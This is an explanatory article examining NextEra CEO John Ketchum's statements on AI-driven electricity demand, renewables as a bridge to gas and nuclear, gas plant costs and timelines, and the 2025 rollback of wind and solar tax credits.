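# NextEra CEO John Ketchum on AI power demand and energy policy

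## Who is John Ketchum, and how much new power demand does Ketchum foresee?

John Ketchum is chairman, president and chief executive of NextEra Energy, an electricity company based in Juno Beach, Florida. Worland (2026), in *NextEra Energy*, ranks it as the world's largest electric utility by market value and the biggest producer of renewable energy. Ketchum joined as a lawyer more than two decades ago, held a dozen other posts, including chief financial officer, and became chief executive in 2022, according to *‘A technology company that delivers electricity’*, an interview by the consulting firm McKinsey.

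Since 2024 Ketchum has consistently told investors, industry conferences and lawmakers that American electricity use is about to jump, partly because of the data centers that run artificial intelligence. He argues that the new users want power sooner than anyone can build gas and nuclear plants, so wind, solar and batteries have to fill the gap. NextEra sells all three on a very large scale, which is a reason to check his numbers rather than dismiss them. His argument depends on how big the jump will be.

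### How NextEra earns money from rising demand

Florida Power & Light (FPL), one of NextEra's two main businesses, is a regulated utility with more than six million customer accounts, according to a University of Iowa student analysis (2026). The Florida Public Service Commission sets FPL's rates, which include a return on the shareholders' money invested in plants and wires. A rate settlement that FPL proposed in August 2025 put the midpoint of that return at 10.95%. Rising demand gives FPL a case for building more, which increases the investment on which it earns that return. NextEra's finance chief, Mike Dunn, told analysts in October 2025 that FPL's earnings had risen mainly because this invested capital grew by about 8%, according to the *Earnings call transcript* (2025) published by Investing.com.

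NextEra Energy Resources, which has no captive customers, develops and builds power projects across the country and sells the output to utilities, cooperatives, cities and technology companies. It usually sells under power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts at agreed prices. Some of the most sought-after buyers are hyperscalers, companies such as Google and Microsoft that run very large data centers. In October 2025, Google agreed to buy power for 25 years from Duane Arnold, a closed 615-megawatt nuclear plant in Iowa that NextEra intends to restart.

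NextEra's backlog consists of projects that have signed customers but are not yet running. In July 2024 it held about 22.6 gigawatts of renewables and storage, according to MarketBeat's *NextEra Energy Q2 2024 Earnings Report* (2024). By October 2026 it held about 36.7 gigawatts, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NextEra Energy Q3 2026* (2026). This rise of more than 60% in 27 months is good evidence that customers want what NextEra sells, but weaker evidence about demand across the country, since NextEra may have won some of that business from competitors.

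A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts of power, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a plant running at one gigawatt for an hour delivers one gigawatt-hour. Because a reactor runs nearly all the time, it delivers about four times as much energy in a year as a solar farm with the same rating. A battery produces no energy but stores it for later use. Some forecasts of demand are for the energy that customers use in a year, and others are for peak demand, the most power the grid must supply at any one moment, but Ketchum's best-known number is for new power plants.

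### What Ketchum has said about demand, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024, at S&P Global's CERAWeek energy conference in Houston, Ketchum said that power demand had been flat for years but was set to climb because of AI, cloud computing, the return of manufacturing to the United States and a general shift to electricity (Micek, 2024). On NextEra's July 2024 earnings call, he told analysts that demand would grow four times faster over the next two decades than over the previous two, and that the nation must embrace "an all-of-the-above strategy" of renewables, storage, gas and nuclear.

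By January 2025 the multiple had risen from four to six. S&P Global's *CERAWEEK* (2025) reports that at the next CERAWeek, on March 10, 2025, Ketchum forecast "about a 55% increase in power demand" over 20 years. On the first-quarter earnings call in April 2025, he said the country would need more than 450 GW of new generation by 2030 (MarketBeat, *NextEra Energy Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). On the October 2025 call he said that "America is in a golden age of power demand", which S&P Global (2025) quoted in its report on the Google deal.

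In April 2026 Ketchum described demand as "accelerating" and spoke of "speed to power", or how soon a new electricity user can get supply. He presents this as what data center customers want most. Brian Bolster, then finance chief, had already warned on the July 2024 call that a new site could wait three to seven years or longer for a grid connection. He said NextEra could improve its "speed to market" by adding solar panels and batteries at sites that already had a connection. Ketchum told McKinsey that a data center without its own generation joins a line of about five years, while one that brings its own can start much sooner.

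Press accounts of NextEra's third-quarter results in October 2026 included no new national forecast. Ketchum did reaffirm that earnings per share should rise by at least 8% a year through 2032, and he set the same pace as a target through 2035. The mix of projects had also shifted toward gas. More than 18 of the 20-odd gigawatts that NextEra was planning for data centers were gas-fired, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *NextEra 3Q* (2026).

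### What "six-fold" means

The six-fold figure is Ketchum's most quoted demand claim and the easiest to misread. At CERAWeek in 2025, he forecast a six-fold increase, comparing the next 20 years with the last 20, and gave the 55% figure in the next sentence. The two figures are consistent only if the percentage growth in demand over the next 20 years is six times that of the last 20. A 55% rise would then imply that demand grew by 55 ÷ 6, or about 9%, over the last 20 years. A grid that supplied 100 units of electricity in 2005 would have supplied about 109 in 2025 and would supply about 169 in 2045.

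To reach six times its present level in 20 years, power demand would have to grow by an average of 9.4% a year. U.S. demand has not grown that fast in any decade since the Second World War. Growth was fastest in the 1950s, averaging 8.8% a year as households bought their first large appliances, according to figures that Rob Gramlich, president of the consultancy Grid Strategies, gave to a Federal Reserve Bank audience (Gramlich (2024), in *The Era of Flat Power Demand is Over*).

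Several reports still omitted the comparison. Energy Central's *NextEra Energy CEO John Ketchum says we risk “losing the AI race”*, a summary of a June 2025 Politico interview, described the country as facing "a sixfold spike in electricity demand". S&P Global (2025), covering the January 2025 earnings call, reported that NextEra expected demand to grow sixfold over 20 years.

Even on the correct reading, the multiple is unstable because the earlier growth it is measured against is so small. Gramlich's figures show average growth of 0.7% a year in the 2000s and 0.6% in the 2010s, or about 14% over the two decades. A 55% rise is about four times that, not six. Ketchum's 20 years start and end later, which may explain the difference, but a multiple that changes this much with the starting year is a poor guide to how many power plants are needed.

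The 55% forecast is more useful. Over 20 years, it is about 2.2% a year, a little below the 2.4% that Gramlich gives for the 1990s and well below the 3.0% of the 1980s. That would still be a real change from the flat years after 2000, and each percentage point now means more new plants because the grid is larger. But the growth rate is hard to reconcile with Ketchum's remark, on the April 2025 call, that the country had seen nothing like this demand since the end of World War II.

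### The 80% figure

In its account of the January 2025 call, S&P Global also reported that NextEra expected US power demand to rise by more than 80% in the next five years. That figure cannot be right, because it would require growth of about 12.5% a year, and just over six weeks later Ketchum forecast 55% growth over the next 20 years.

The number almost certainly comes from Grid Strategies, a consultancy that in 2023 added up the forecasts grid planners file with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Utility Dive reported that the planners expected demand to grow by 4.7% over five years, up from the 2.6% they had forecast a year earlier. Expected growth was therefore 81% higher, though demand itself was forecast to rise by less than 5%. Urgent Communications correctly described the 81% as a rise in the growth forecast in its headline, *U.S. electricity-load growth forecast jumps 81%,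 led by data centers, industry*.

Ketchum has blurred this distinction too. At CERAWeek in March 2024, he first said, nearly correctly, that the estimate of five-year growth was up 81%. Moments later he described electric demand as "looking at an 81% increase" and said the industry would have to install 375 to 450 GW of renewables over seven years to accommodate it. S&P Global paraphrased the January 2025 remark rather than quoting it, so that slip could be the reporter's or Ketchum's. Either way, it looks like the same mistake as with the six-fold figure, where an increase in demand growth was taken for an increase in demand.

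### 450 gigawatts by 2030

Two months after the April 2025 call, Ketchum (2025) wrote in the *Fortune* commentary *I run a $145 billion U.S. energy company* that the 450 GW was needed within five years, and likened it to adding enough generation for 11 Floridas. That is 90 GW a year, or about 79 GW a year if the period runs from April 2025 to the end of 2030.

According to Ketchum, the industry installed roughly 140 GW of renewables in the seven years to early 2024, or 20 GW a year, and built just over 40 GW of gas and nuclear plants in the five years to mid-2025, or about 8 GW a year. The periods do not match exactly, but together the figures suggest a pace of around 28 GW a year, less than a third of what Ketchum calls for. NextEra, one of the country's leading builders, put about 8.7 GW of renewables and storage into service in 2024, about a tenth of the yearly requirement.

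Ketchum gives no source for the 450 GW in the commentary. The figure is for new generating capacity, though it is easy to mistake for a forecast of demand. Some of the new plants would replace old ones. On the July 2024 call, Ketchum separated "replacement cycle" demand, which comes from the retirement of older and costlier plants, from newer "growth cycle" demand. The capacity needed also depends on which types of plant are built. Solar and wind farms produce less energy per gigawatt than gas or nuclear plants, and the grid can rely on less of their capacity when demand peaks, so a country that builds mostly solar and wind must install more gigawatts to meet the same demand than one that builds mostly gas.

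This weakens one of Ketchum's favorite comparisons. On the April 2025 call, Ketchum expected 75 GW of new gas plants by 2030 and called that "nowhere close" to the 450 GW required. The remaining 375 GW is also the low end of the renewables forecast from March 2024. If the 450 GW would be largely renewables, new gas plants would meet a larger share of the need than 75 out of 450, though they would still fall short.

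### How much of the growth comes from AI

Ketchum told McKinsey in an interview after the Google deal that about a third of the growth in US power demand comes from data centers. He did not break down the rest there, but elsewhere he has named new factories, the electrification of industry and, in Florida, new residents. FPL expected to add roughly 335,000 customer accounts between 2025 and 2029.

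A third is a modest share compared with other estimates. Grid Strategies expects peak demand to rise by 166 GW over five years, according to Energy Central's *U.S. Peak Load Growth to Soar Principally Due to Data Centers*. Data centers account for about 90 GW of that increase (54%), manufacturing for another 30 GW (18%), and everything else for the remaining 28%. The gap may partly reflect the different time spans, since data centers could dominate growth over the next five years but matter less over 20. In any case, Ketchum has not inflated AI's role. By the one-third figure, most of the growth would come even if the AI boom faded.

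### Other forecasts, and data centers that may never open

The 166 GW forecast comes from *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, November 2025), a Grid Strategies report. The equivalent forecast in the firm's 2023 report was 38 GW, which John Wilson, one of its analysts, remembers thinking was "huge", according to Latitude Media. The 2025 report also has a six-fold figure, but it is unrelated to Ketchum's and refers to the rise in the five-year forecast of peak growth from 24 GW to 166 GW in three years.

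Wilson and colleagues expect US electricity use to grow by 5.7% a year and peak demand by 3.7%. At 5.7% a year, electricity use would rise 32% in five years and pass Ketchum's 55% in about eight. No decade since the 1960s has seen growth that fast. If these forecasts hold, Ketchum's 20-year figure from March 2025 was too low, and the comparison with the postwar years is fair after all. McKinsey's own forecast is much closer to Ketchum's, with North American demand rising more than 50% over 15 years, or about 2.7% a year.

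The Grid Strategies totals, however, start from the utilities' own forecasts, and a utility that expects more demand can justify building more. Developers also inflate the forecasts by proposing data centers they may never build and by taking the same project to more than one utility, so that it is counted more than once. According to the Institute for Energy Research, a think tank, Grid Strategies itself found that utilities may be overstating data center demand by as much as 40%. The consultancy compared the utilities' forecasts with other estimates, such as those based on the technical bottlenecks that limit how fast the industry can expand.

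Industry estimates put new data center demand at 60 to 65 GW by about 2030, compared with the 90 GW that utilities forecast. Using the lower range reduces the forecast five-year rise in peak demand from 166 GW to between 136 and 141 GW, which is still more than three times the 2023 forecast. For the country, the uncertainty is therefore about how fast demand will grow. The risk is greater for a single utility, because one canceled data center campus can leave it with a power plant and no customer to pay for it.

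Oladolapo Bello, a business manager at NextEra, argued on December 3, 2026 that utilities should not treat every announced data center as an equally sound basis for long-term investment, and that they need better ways to judge whether the demand will last (Bello (2026), in *Not every planned data center is a reliable infrastructure investment*). In October 2026, NextEra was in talks over 30 possible sites for large data centers and expected the number to reach 40 by the end of the year, but 24/7 Wall St. lists signed agreements for only three projects, in Texas and Pennsylvania.

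## Why does Ketchum call renewables a bridge to gas and nuclear?

Ketchum calls renewables and batteries a "bridge" because they can supply more power before new gas and nuclear plants are ready. He does not argue that they should replace those plants. Customers want more electricity now, and a developer can build wind, solar and storage in 12 to 18 months, while a new gas plant would not be ready until the early 2030s and a new reactor until at least 2035. If the country stopped building renewables, demand would keep rising for years without enough new supply to meet it.

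Ketchum set out the argument at length on the April 2025 earnings call. According to the *Earnings call transcript*, he used "energy realism" to mean embracing every form of energy and accepting that the demand has already arrived. He used "energy pragmatism" to mean recognizing that some technologies are ready at scale while others need more time, with trade-offs in timing and cost. Energy realism is the same as an all-of-the-above policy, so his bridge argument depends on energy pragmatism, which ranks energy sources by how soon they are available and puts renewables, NextEra's specialty, first.

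The table lists the dates and costs Ketchum gave in 2025 at the CERAWeek conference in March, on the April call and at a Politico summit in June. Volcovici (2025) covered the summit for Reuters in *NextEra CEO says renewables needed as bridge to expanding gas power*.

| Source of power | When new supply can arrive | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wind, solar and batteries | 12 to 18 months | Cheapest; batteries cost less than half as much as gas plants |
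| Gas | 2030 or later (March); 2032 (June) | $2,400 per kilowatt, or $2,600 to $2,800 with tariffs |
| New nuclear | 2035 or later | Much more than gas |

On the April call Ketchum also ruled out two shortcuts. The country has few closed reactors it could restart, and keeping open every coal plant due to retire would save only about 40 GW.

The fossil fuel industry used to present gas as the "bridge fuel" that would serve until zero-carbon power became cheaper and easier to build. In *Meet America's new 'bridge fuel'*, Tomich (2025) called Ketchum's version a 180-degree turn. Ketchum's argument suits a Republican administration that favors gas and nuclear, because he makes the case for renewables only over the next several years and leaves the long term to those sources.

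Some supporters of renewables dislike it for the same reason. CleanTechnica's *Renewables as a Bridge to Gas?* (2025) objects to treating the cheapest and fastest sources as a stopgap until the country can build more expensive ones. The metaphor is loose. Ketchum told CERAWeek that everything NextEra builds, including renewables, lasts 30 to 40 years, so a solar farm finished in 2026 would still be running in 2056, long after the new gas plants came online.

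### Why new gas plants take so long

Ketchum names turbines, labor, tariffs and pipelines as causes. NextEra has built 16 GW of gas plants over two decades and operates 26 GW, according to Gas Outlook's *Costs to build gas plants triple, says CEO of NextEra Energy*, so he knows the business firsthand.

A developer cannot build a gas plant without a turbine, and few companies make the large models. A spokesperson for GE Vernova, one of those companies, told Gas Outlook in 2025 that its order backlog stretched through 2028 and that only a small portion of the orders related to data centers. The company planned to raise output to 70 to 80 heavy-duty turbines a year from the second half of 2026, and to ship about 20 GW a year from 2027. Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, a think tank, doubts that this will clear the backlog. He argues that GE Vernova prefers a long order book and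 steady earnings to spending heavily on new factories.

The shortage of workers may be harder to fix. A combined-cycle plant uses the waste heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine, and building one takes about 1,000 workers from dozens of specialized trades. Ketchum said on the April call that contractors were hiring thousands of extra people because so many left for better pay at gas export terminals, chip factories and data centers, while others lacked the skills. Data centers are therefore competing for the workers who would build their power plants. Ketchum said a combined-cycle plant now took six years or more to build, up from four and a half.

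He also said that tariffs had hit gas turbines harder than solar, wind or storage. That comparison reflects NextEra's own position, because its contracts pushed most tariff costs onto suppliers. The company put its remaining exposure at under $150 million on $75 billion of planned spending. Ketchum expected smaller developers to struggle and called their trouble a "huge opportunity" for NextEra, Utility Dive reported.

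He has said less about pipelines. At CERAWeek he said that a developer who has found the workers still has "to find a way to get the gas there". In January 2025 he had said that new gas generation would not be available at scale until 2030, and then only in certain parts of the country, according to S&P Global.

### What a gas plant costs

Ketchum also gave his best-known cost figure at CERAWeek, where he said NextEra built its last gas plant in 2022 for $785 per kilowatt and that the same plant would now cost $2,400 per kilowatt. For a 1 GW plant, that is an increase from $785 million to $2.4 billion, slightly more than triple. In April he gave a range of $2,600 to $2,800 per kilowatt after tariffs, which would bring the price of a 1 GW plant to between $2.6 billion and $2.8 billion.

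The starting figure looks sound. The 2022 plant was probably FPL's Dania Beach unit, near Fort Lauderdale. FPL planned 1,163 megawatts there for $888 million, or about $764 per kilowatt, according to the data firm Enerdata. But it built the unit on the site of an existing power station, which probably saved money on land and on grid and pipeline connections. If the $2,400 includes those costs, the actual increase is less than threefold.

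FPL said at the time that the gas unit would cost about $1.3 billion less than the same capacity of solar. So NextEra has not always argued that renewables are cheaper, and its position has changed in line with prices.

Other estimates of today's cost are closer to Ketchum's $2,400 per kilowatt than to the higher, post-tariff range. A speaker quoted in Project Finance's *The Shift Back to Gas* cited about $2,200 per kilowatt from the research firm Wood Mackenzie. JEA, the city-owned utility in Jacksonville, Florida, approved a 657-megawatt gas plant for $1.57 billion. That works out to about $2,390 per kilowatt, although RMI, a research group that promotes clean energy, gives the figure as $2,326.

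A price per kilowatt covers only construction. It leaves out fuel, which solar does not need, and the number of hours a plant can run, which is far higher for gas. Spreading the costs over the electricity produced gives a fairer comparison. On that basis, solar cost $38 to $78 per megawatt-hour in 2025 and combined-cycle gas cost $48 to $107, according to Claims Journal's *Renewable Energy Remains Cheapest Power Builds as New Gas Plants Get Pricier* (2025). Solar is cheaper at both ends, but the ranges overlap, so a good gas project can cost less than a poor solar one. The solar figures also exclude batteries.

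RMI compared the Jacksonville plant with a portfolio of clean sources in 72 scenarios, and the clean portfolio was cheaper in more than 80% of them. RMI left out the lowest cost estimates for the gas plant, which came from JEA's own 2023 plan, because recent estimates were much higher. That was reasonable, given the price JEA then approved.

### Whether the dates hold up

In March 2025 Ketchum said new gas would arrive in 2030 or later. By June he told the Politico audience that it would take at least seven years, until 2032. Yet he also expected 75 GW of new gas plants by 2030. These statements are consistent only if the later date applies to developers who had not yet ordered a turbine. Ketchum allowed for this at CERAWeek, where he counted gas projects that already had turbines among the cheaper near-term options, according to S&P Global.

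For a developer starting from nothing, the evidence supports Ketchum. Two Kentucky utilities had to pay GE Vernova $25 million just to reserve a turbine for a plant due in 2030, according to GridLab (2025). JEA expects its plant in 2031 or 2032. In *NextEra Energy secures $5.7B to support federal energy 'hub' projects*, Penrod (2026) reported in October that NextEra plans up to 10 GW of gas generation at two data center sites in Texas and Pennsylvania, to be completed in 2032.

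Some gas power may come sooner. On the July 2026 earnings call, an analyst recalled NextEra saying that the Texas project might start up in late 2027 or early 2028, according to a transcript published by VectorShift. Austin Knight, a vice president at Chevron, argued in March 2025 that with advance planning, gas could compete with renewables on speed and cost. Chevron also wants to sell power to data centers, so Knight has as much at stake as Ketchum.

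The turbine shortage may also ease. GridLab notes that the market has always moved in cycles, and that as recently as 2022 buyers could expect prices to fall by 5% to 10%. Manufacturers are expanding cautiously because they remember the glut of the early 2000s, so supply is unlikely to recover suddenly.

The figure of 12 to 18 months for renewables needs more qualification than the gas dates because it appears to cover only construction by a company that already has its equipment, permits and grid connection. NextEra often has all three. By July 2026 it had secured solar panels and batteries through 2029 and enough transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, to last the decade. Other developers may wait far longer. One buyer quoted by Project Finance had just ordered high-voltage transformers with a delivery time of about 48 months, and said 30 months was the best case at lower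 voltages.

Arun raised the same objection, telling Gas Outlook that transformer shortages and the wait for a grid connection slow renewables too. NextEra itself removed 900 megawatts from its backlog in the third quarter of 2025 because of permitting and other delays, though Ketchum expected most or all of it to return, according to Utility Dive. Ketchum's comparison is uneven because his gas timeline includes the wait for a turbine, while his renewables timeline seems to leave out the wait for a grid connection. Renewables are probably still faster, but for many developers by a few years rather than five or more.

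### Chris Wright's objection, and the limits of batteries

US Energy Secretary Chris Wright opened CERAWeek in March 2025 with nearly the opposite message. He said that wind, solar and batteries had problems of scale and cost, and that there was also "simply no physical way" they could replace the many uses of natural gas. McDonnell asked Ketchum about this at a Semafor event that evening and reported his reply in *Trump's Big Oil bear hug won't help the AI race* (2025). Ketchum said that renewables with batteries were the cheapest and fastest way to supply data centers, and that the country should not rely on gas alone just when gas plants cost more than ever.

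The two were partly answering different questions. Gas also heats buildings and supplies chemical plants, and Ketchum has never proposed that solar farms replace it in those uses. He wants more gas plants himself, and in January 2025 NextEra agreed with GE Vernova to develop gas generation together and own it equally. The remaining dispute is whether renewables can meet most of the growth in electricity demand until the new gas plants are ready.

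The best argument on Wright's side is that the grid needs firm capacity, meaning generation it can count on whenever customers need it. A gigawatt of solar panels may add a lot of energy over a year but almost no help at a winter evening peak, because it produces nothing after dark. A gas plant of the same capacity can run even on a still winter night.

Ketchum's answer is storage. On the April 2025 call, he described renewables and batteries as the lowest-cost source of both "power generation and capacity", according to AllMind AI's *Q1 2025 Nextera Energy Inc Earnings Call*. After meeting NextEra, JP Morgan analysts wrote that storage could cover more than 70% of what a typical gas "peaker" generates, at a meaningfully lower cost. Batteries are best suited to the work peakers do, which is to supply power only when demand is highest, often for a few hours at a time.

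Batteries are much less suited to running a data center all night. NextEra's existing batteries typically discharge for four hours, and in July 2026 Ketchum spoke of extending some of them to eight. A 1 GW four-hour battery holds 4 gigawatt-hours, but a 1 GW data center needs 14 gigawatt-hours to run through a 14-hour winter night, or three and a half such batteries. Ketchum says batteries cost less than half as much as gas plants. If he meant four-hour batteries, and each cost exactly half as much as a gas plant of the same power, three and a half would cost 1.75 times as much as the gas plant. The gas plant would also need fuel, but the batteries would need a solar or wind farm to charge them, and several cloudy, windless days would still leave them empty.

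Ketchum concedes much of this in his own descriptions of NextEra's business. When he announced the GE Vernova agreement, he spoke of pairing renewables "for energy" with gas "for capacity". In his opening remarks on the April 2025 call, he sorted technologies by whether they were ready at scale and did not describe gas and nuclear as "baseload", the usual term for plants that run around the clock. By July 2026 he was using the word. He said that about 90% of FPL's generation mix was "anchored in baseload gas-fired and nuclear generation", and that this was why the utility could add cheap solar and storage.

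FPL, Ketchum's favorite example of his approach working, plans to raise solar from about 9% of its generation in 2024 to 35% in 2034 while adding 7.6 GW of batteries. Its plan is evidence that a utility with a large firm fleet can add a lot of solar, though a region without such a fleet would find that harder.

### New nuclear, on someone else's risk

Ketchum expects nuclear to come last, and his doubts about it are mainly about cost. In January 2025 he said NextEra was studying small modular reactors (SMRs), proposed reactors that would be smaller than today's and largely factory-built. He added that "we are unlikely to add multiple gigawatts of new nuclear to the grid" within a decade. In April he said SMRs were at best ten years away from deployment at scale and would cost far more than gas.

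By October 2025 Ketchum sounded keener on SMRs. Utility Dive reported that he told analysts there was room for about 6 GW of them at NextEra's Point Beach plant in Wisconsin, Seabrook in New Hampshire and the closed Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. In January 2026 he repeated the figure and said NextEra was closely evaluating the companies that design the reactors, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). But NextEra has not committed to building the 6 GW, so the figure does not contradict his forecast from the year before.

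On the July 2026 call, Ketchum said NextEra would invest only a small, capped amount in new reactors and would not take the risk of cost overruns. The customer, the federal government, the reactor maker and possibly the construction contractor would share that risk through what he called an "insurance tower". The first reactors of a new design are the hardest to finance because they are the most likely to go over budget. Georgia's two new Vogtle reactors, the first to be both started and finished in the United States in decades, came online seven years late and $17 billion over budget, according to RTO Insider's *NIA*. That record makes Ketchum's caution understandable, but if every company with NextEra's experience sets the same terms, new nuclear will depend on governments and technology companies accepting the risk, and 2035 could prove optimistic.

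### Shortages, higher bills and the AI race

Ketchum's warnings about going without the bridge grew sharper during 2025. In January he said the country might miss chances to extend its lead in AI. In March he predicted an affordability crisis, with "utility bills going through the roof". At the Politico summit in June, while Congress was considering cuts to clean-energy tax credits, he said that taking renewables "off the table" would cause "a real power shortage problem". He said it would also mean that "we will lose the AI race" and would halt the country's economic expansion (Domínguez, 2025, *NextEra Energy CEO urges Republicans to keep renewables on the table*).

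A rough calculation supports the shortage warning. Grid Strategies forecasts that peak demand will rise by 136 to 166 GW in five years, depending on how many data centers open. Ketchum's 75 GW of new gas would leave a gap of 61 to 91 GW, even if no coal plant closes. If 40 GW of coal retires as planned, the gap is 101 to 131 GW. Spare capacity already on the grid could cover some of that, as could customers who agree to use less at peak times. That would still leave a very large gap to close without new batteries, and solar alone would not close it after sunset.

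The gap is much smaller than the 375 GW implied by Ketchum's figures, and it would appear in full only if the country stopped building renewables and storage altogether. Congress was debating whether to end subsidies. Ending them would make the projects more expensive but would not ban them.

Some evidence supports his price warning, at least for buyers of long-term contracts. In October 2025, Ketchum told analysts that returns were the best he had seen in the industry because demand exceeded supply. In the second quarter of 2026, NextEra renewed contracts on existing projects for about $20 per megawatt-hour (two cents per kilowatt-hour) more than recent prices. These increases came while developers were still building renewables, and they benefited NextEra, which earns more from its existing plants when power is scarce.

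The AI warning is the weakest of the three. Ketchum expects 75 GW of gas by 2030, which is more than the 60 to 65 GW of new data center demand in the industry estimates. Much of that gas may arrive late in the period, and not always where the data centers are. But technology companies can usually outbid other buyers for power, so a shortage would probably raise bills or delay connections for households and factories before the United States lost its lead in AI.

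## What did Ketchum say about the 2025 rollback of wind and solar tax credits?

Ketchum lobbied against the rollback until Congress passed it, then told investors that NextEra was protected and would probably gain from it. In March 2025 he publicly backed a plea to lawmakers not to touch the credits. On July 23, less than three weeks after President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (OBBBA), he called the outcome "tough but constructive". The two positions can be reconciled because the law treated NextEra's projects very differently from those of developers who had not yet started building.

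### What the credits were worth

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered developers of zero-emission power plants a choice of two federal tax credits. The production credit was worth about $30 for each megawatt-hour a plant generated in its first ten years. The investment credit covered 30% of the cost of building the plant. The act set no cap on the total cost, and neither credit would start to phase out until after 2032.

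Solar power cost $38 to $78 per megawatt-hour in 2025 before any credit, so a $30 credit was a large part of the price. Developers compete for long-term contracts and pass much of the credit on to the buyer. A developer that still qualifies for the credit can therefore underbid one that doesn't.

A company can use a tax credit only if it owes enough tax, and a developer that builds a lot often owes little. Before 2022, developers mostly solved this with "tax equity", in which a bank bought part of the project to claim the credits. The 2022 act also let developers sell the credits to an unrelated company for cash, a right known as transferability. A developer with $100 million of credits might sell them for $95 million to a retailer, which would cut its tax bill by $100 million.

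### What Ketchum told Washington

At CERAWeek in March 2025, Ketchum pointed to a letter in which 21 House members asked the chairmen of Congress's tax-writing committees to protect the credits and companies' ability to sell them, S&P Global reported. All 21 were Republicans. By NextEra's April earnings call, four senators had signed a similar letter.

Ketchum spent much of that call on transferability, which he said went "hand in glove" with the credits. In the April *Earnings call transcript*, he argued that utilities need it because state regulators will not approve tax equity deals that require them to sell half a plant. He said nuclear developers need it too, because no bank will take a 50% stake in a reactor. Without it, he said, demand for solar panels and batteries would fall, and companies would have less reason to build factories to make them. About 80% of that investment was going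 to Republican areas.

NextEra's own need to sell tax credits was less pressing. Later on the same call, an executive told analysts that the company had used tax equity for two decades before 2022, and that the number of investors offering it had roughly doubled in two years. Selling credits could bring higher returns on some projects, but NextEra could use tax equity instead. Ketchum's argument was therefore stronger for regulated utilities, including his own FPL, than for NextEra Energy Resources.

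Ketchum put the benefit to a utility customer at "a 12% increase in household income", which can't be right because a typical American household spends only 2% to 3% of its income on electricity. He may have meant a saving on the bill.

Ketchum also misjudged the politics. He said the Republicans who had signed the letters "get it". But in May a bill to phase out the credits passed the House by a single vote, so a handful of the 21 could have stopped it. The bill would have required most new wind and solar projects to start construction within 60 days of enactment and to be running by the end of 2028. At the Politico summit in June, where he warned of power shortages, Ketchum said the bill made the incentives unworkable, according to Volcovici.

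### The case for ending the credits

Trump set out the opposing case in an executive order on July 7, 2025. He called wind and solar expensive and unreliable, and said they displaced power plants that could run on demand. He also argued that the subsidies left the country dependent on supply chains controlled by foreign adversaries.

Another argument against the credits follows from Ketchum's own claim that renewables are already the cheapest and fastest source of power. If that is true, it is unclear why taxpayers should help pay for them. A credit moves part of a solar farm's cost from electricity customers to taxpayers without making the farm cheaper to build. The higher bills Ketchum warns about would therefore reflect a shift in who pays as well as a real loss.

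The production credit can also distort electricity markets. A wind farm that earns $30 in credits for every megawatt-hour can still make money when the market price is below zero, while a nuclear plant that cannot easily shut down loses money in those hours.

These are good reasons to phase out a subsidy for a mature industry, but weaker reasons to do it quickly. When demand is rising and new gas plants are years away, a sudden cut is more likely to raise prices or delay projects than to get a dependable alternative built sooner.

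### What the law requires

Under the OBBBA, a wind or solar project keeps its credit if it begins construction by July 4, 2026. A project that starts later must be in service by December 31, 2027, as Current Federal Tax Developments' *The Eradication of the Five Percent Safe Harbor* explains. The law still allows the surviving credits to be sold, except to certain foreign entities.

"Begin construction" has a technical meaning. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes two tests that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) established more than a decade ago. A developer passes the physical work test by starting significant work, either on the site or in a factory making equipment for it. A developer passes the other test by paying or committing at least 5% of the project's total cost. For a $500 million solar farm, a $25 million order of panels could be enough.

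Once construction has begun, a developer must keep building to keep the credit. Under the four-year safe harbor, the IRS treats this requirement as met if the project is in service by the end of the fourth calendar year after the year in which work began. A solar farm begun at any time in 2025 therefore has until the end of 2029.

The foreign-entity rules add another deadline, the end of 2025. Projects that begin construction later lose the credit if too much of their equipment comes from companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. For a wind or solar project begun in 2026, other suppliers must account for at least 40% of the cost of manufactured components.

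| Construction begins | Must be in service by | Limits on foreign equipment |
|---|---|---|
| During 2025 | End of 2029 | No |
| January 1 to July 4, 2026 | End of 2030 | Yes |
| After July 4, 2026 | End of 2027 | Yes |

So a project begun on July 4, 2026 has almost four and a half years to finish, while one begun a day later has less than 18 months. The later project could still finish in time, since Ketchum says NextEra can build in 12 to 18 months, but it has almost no room for delay.

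### Why NextEra was covered through 2029

On the July 2025 call, Ketchum said NextEra had begun construction on enough projects to cover its plans through 2029, the last year the four-year rule protects a project begun in 2025. He also expected NextEra to win business as smaller developers dropped out.

The 5% test helps explain why size matters. Energy Resources expected to spend more than $75 billion through 2028, and 5% of $75 billion is $3.75 billion. A company of NextEra's size can commit that much years before the projects earn anything, while a small developer may struggle to find even $25 million for a project that has no customer yet.

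Ketchum returned to the point in January 2026, after an analyst asked about Google's agreement to buy Intersect, a smaller renewables developer. According to VectorShift's *NEXTERA ENERGY INC Q4 2025 earnings call* (2026), he replied that a small developer would "always" have a small safe harbor position and that the buyer would be stuck with that position because the deadlines had passed. He was right about the foreign-equipment deadline, but the deadline for beginning construction was still more than five months away, so a buyer with Google's money had time to start more projects.

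### The executive order, Interior and the Treasury

In the July 7 order, Trump told the Treasury to tighten the definition of beginning construction and the Interior Department to end any preference for wind and solar. This meant that work NextEra had counted as a start might no longer qualify. Ketchum said the company was covered through 2029 16 days after the order, before the Treasury had written the new rules.

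In mid-July, the Interior Department began sending decisions on wind and solar projects to the secretary's office for extra review. The review can also delay projects on private land, because some of those projects need federal wildlife permits or other approvals.

NextEra's main protection against permitting trouble is its spare sites. Ketchum said in October 2025 that Energy Resources had about 1.5 times the projects it needed through 2030, so it could lose a third of them and still meet its plans. According to VectorShift's summary of that call, a permitting delay pushed 250 megawatts from 2025 into 2026. Even if a federal agency caused the entire delay, it affected less than 1% of NextEra's backlog.

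The Treasury followed in August with Notice 2025-42. It removed the 5% test for all wind projects and for solar projects above 1.5 megawatts, leaving them only the physical work test, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. Projects started before September 2, 2025 kept their protection, which removed most of the threat to NextEra.

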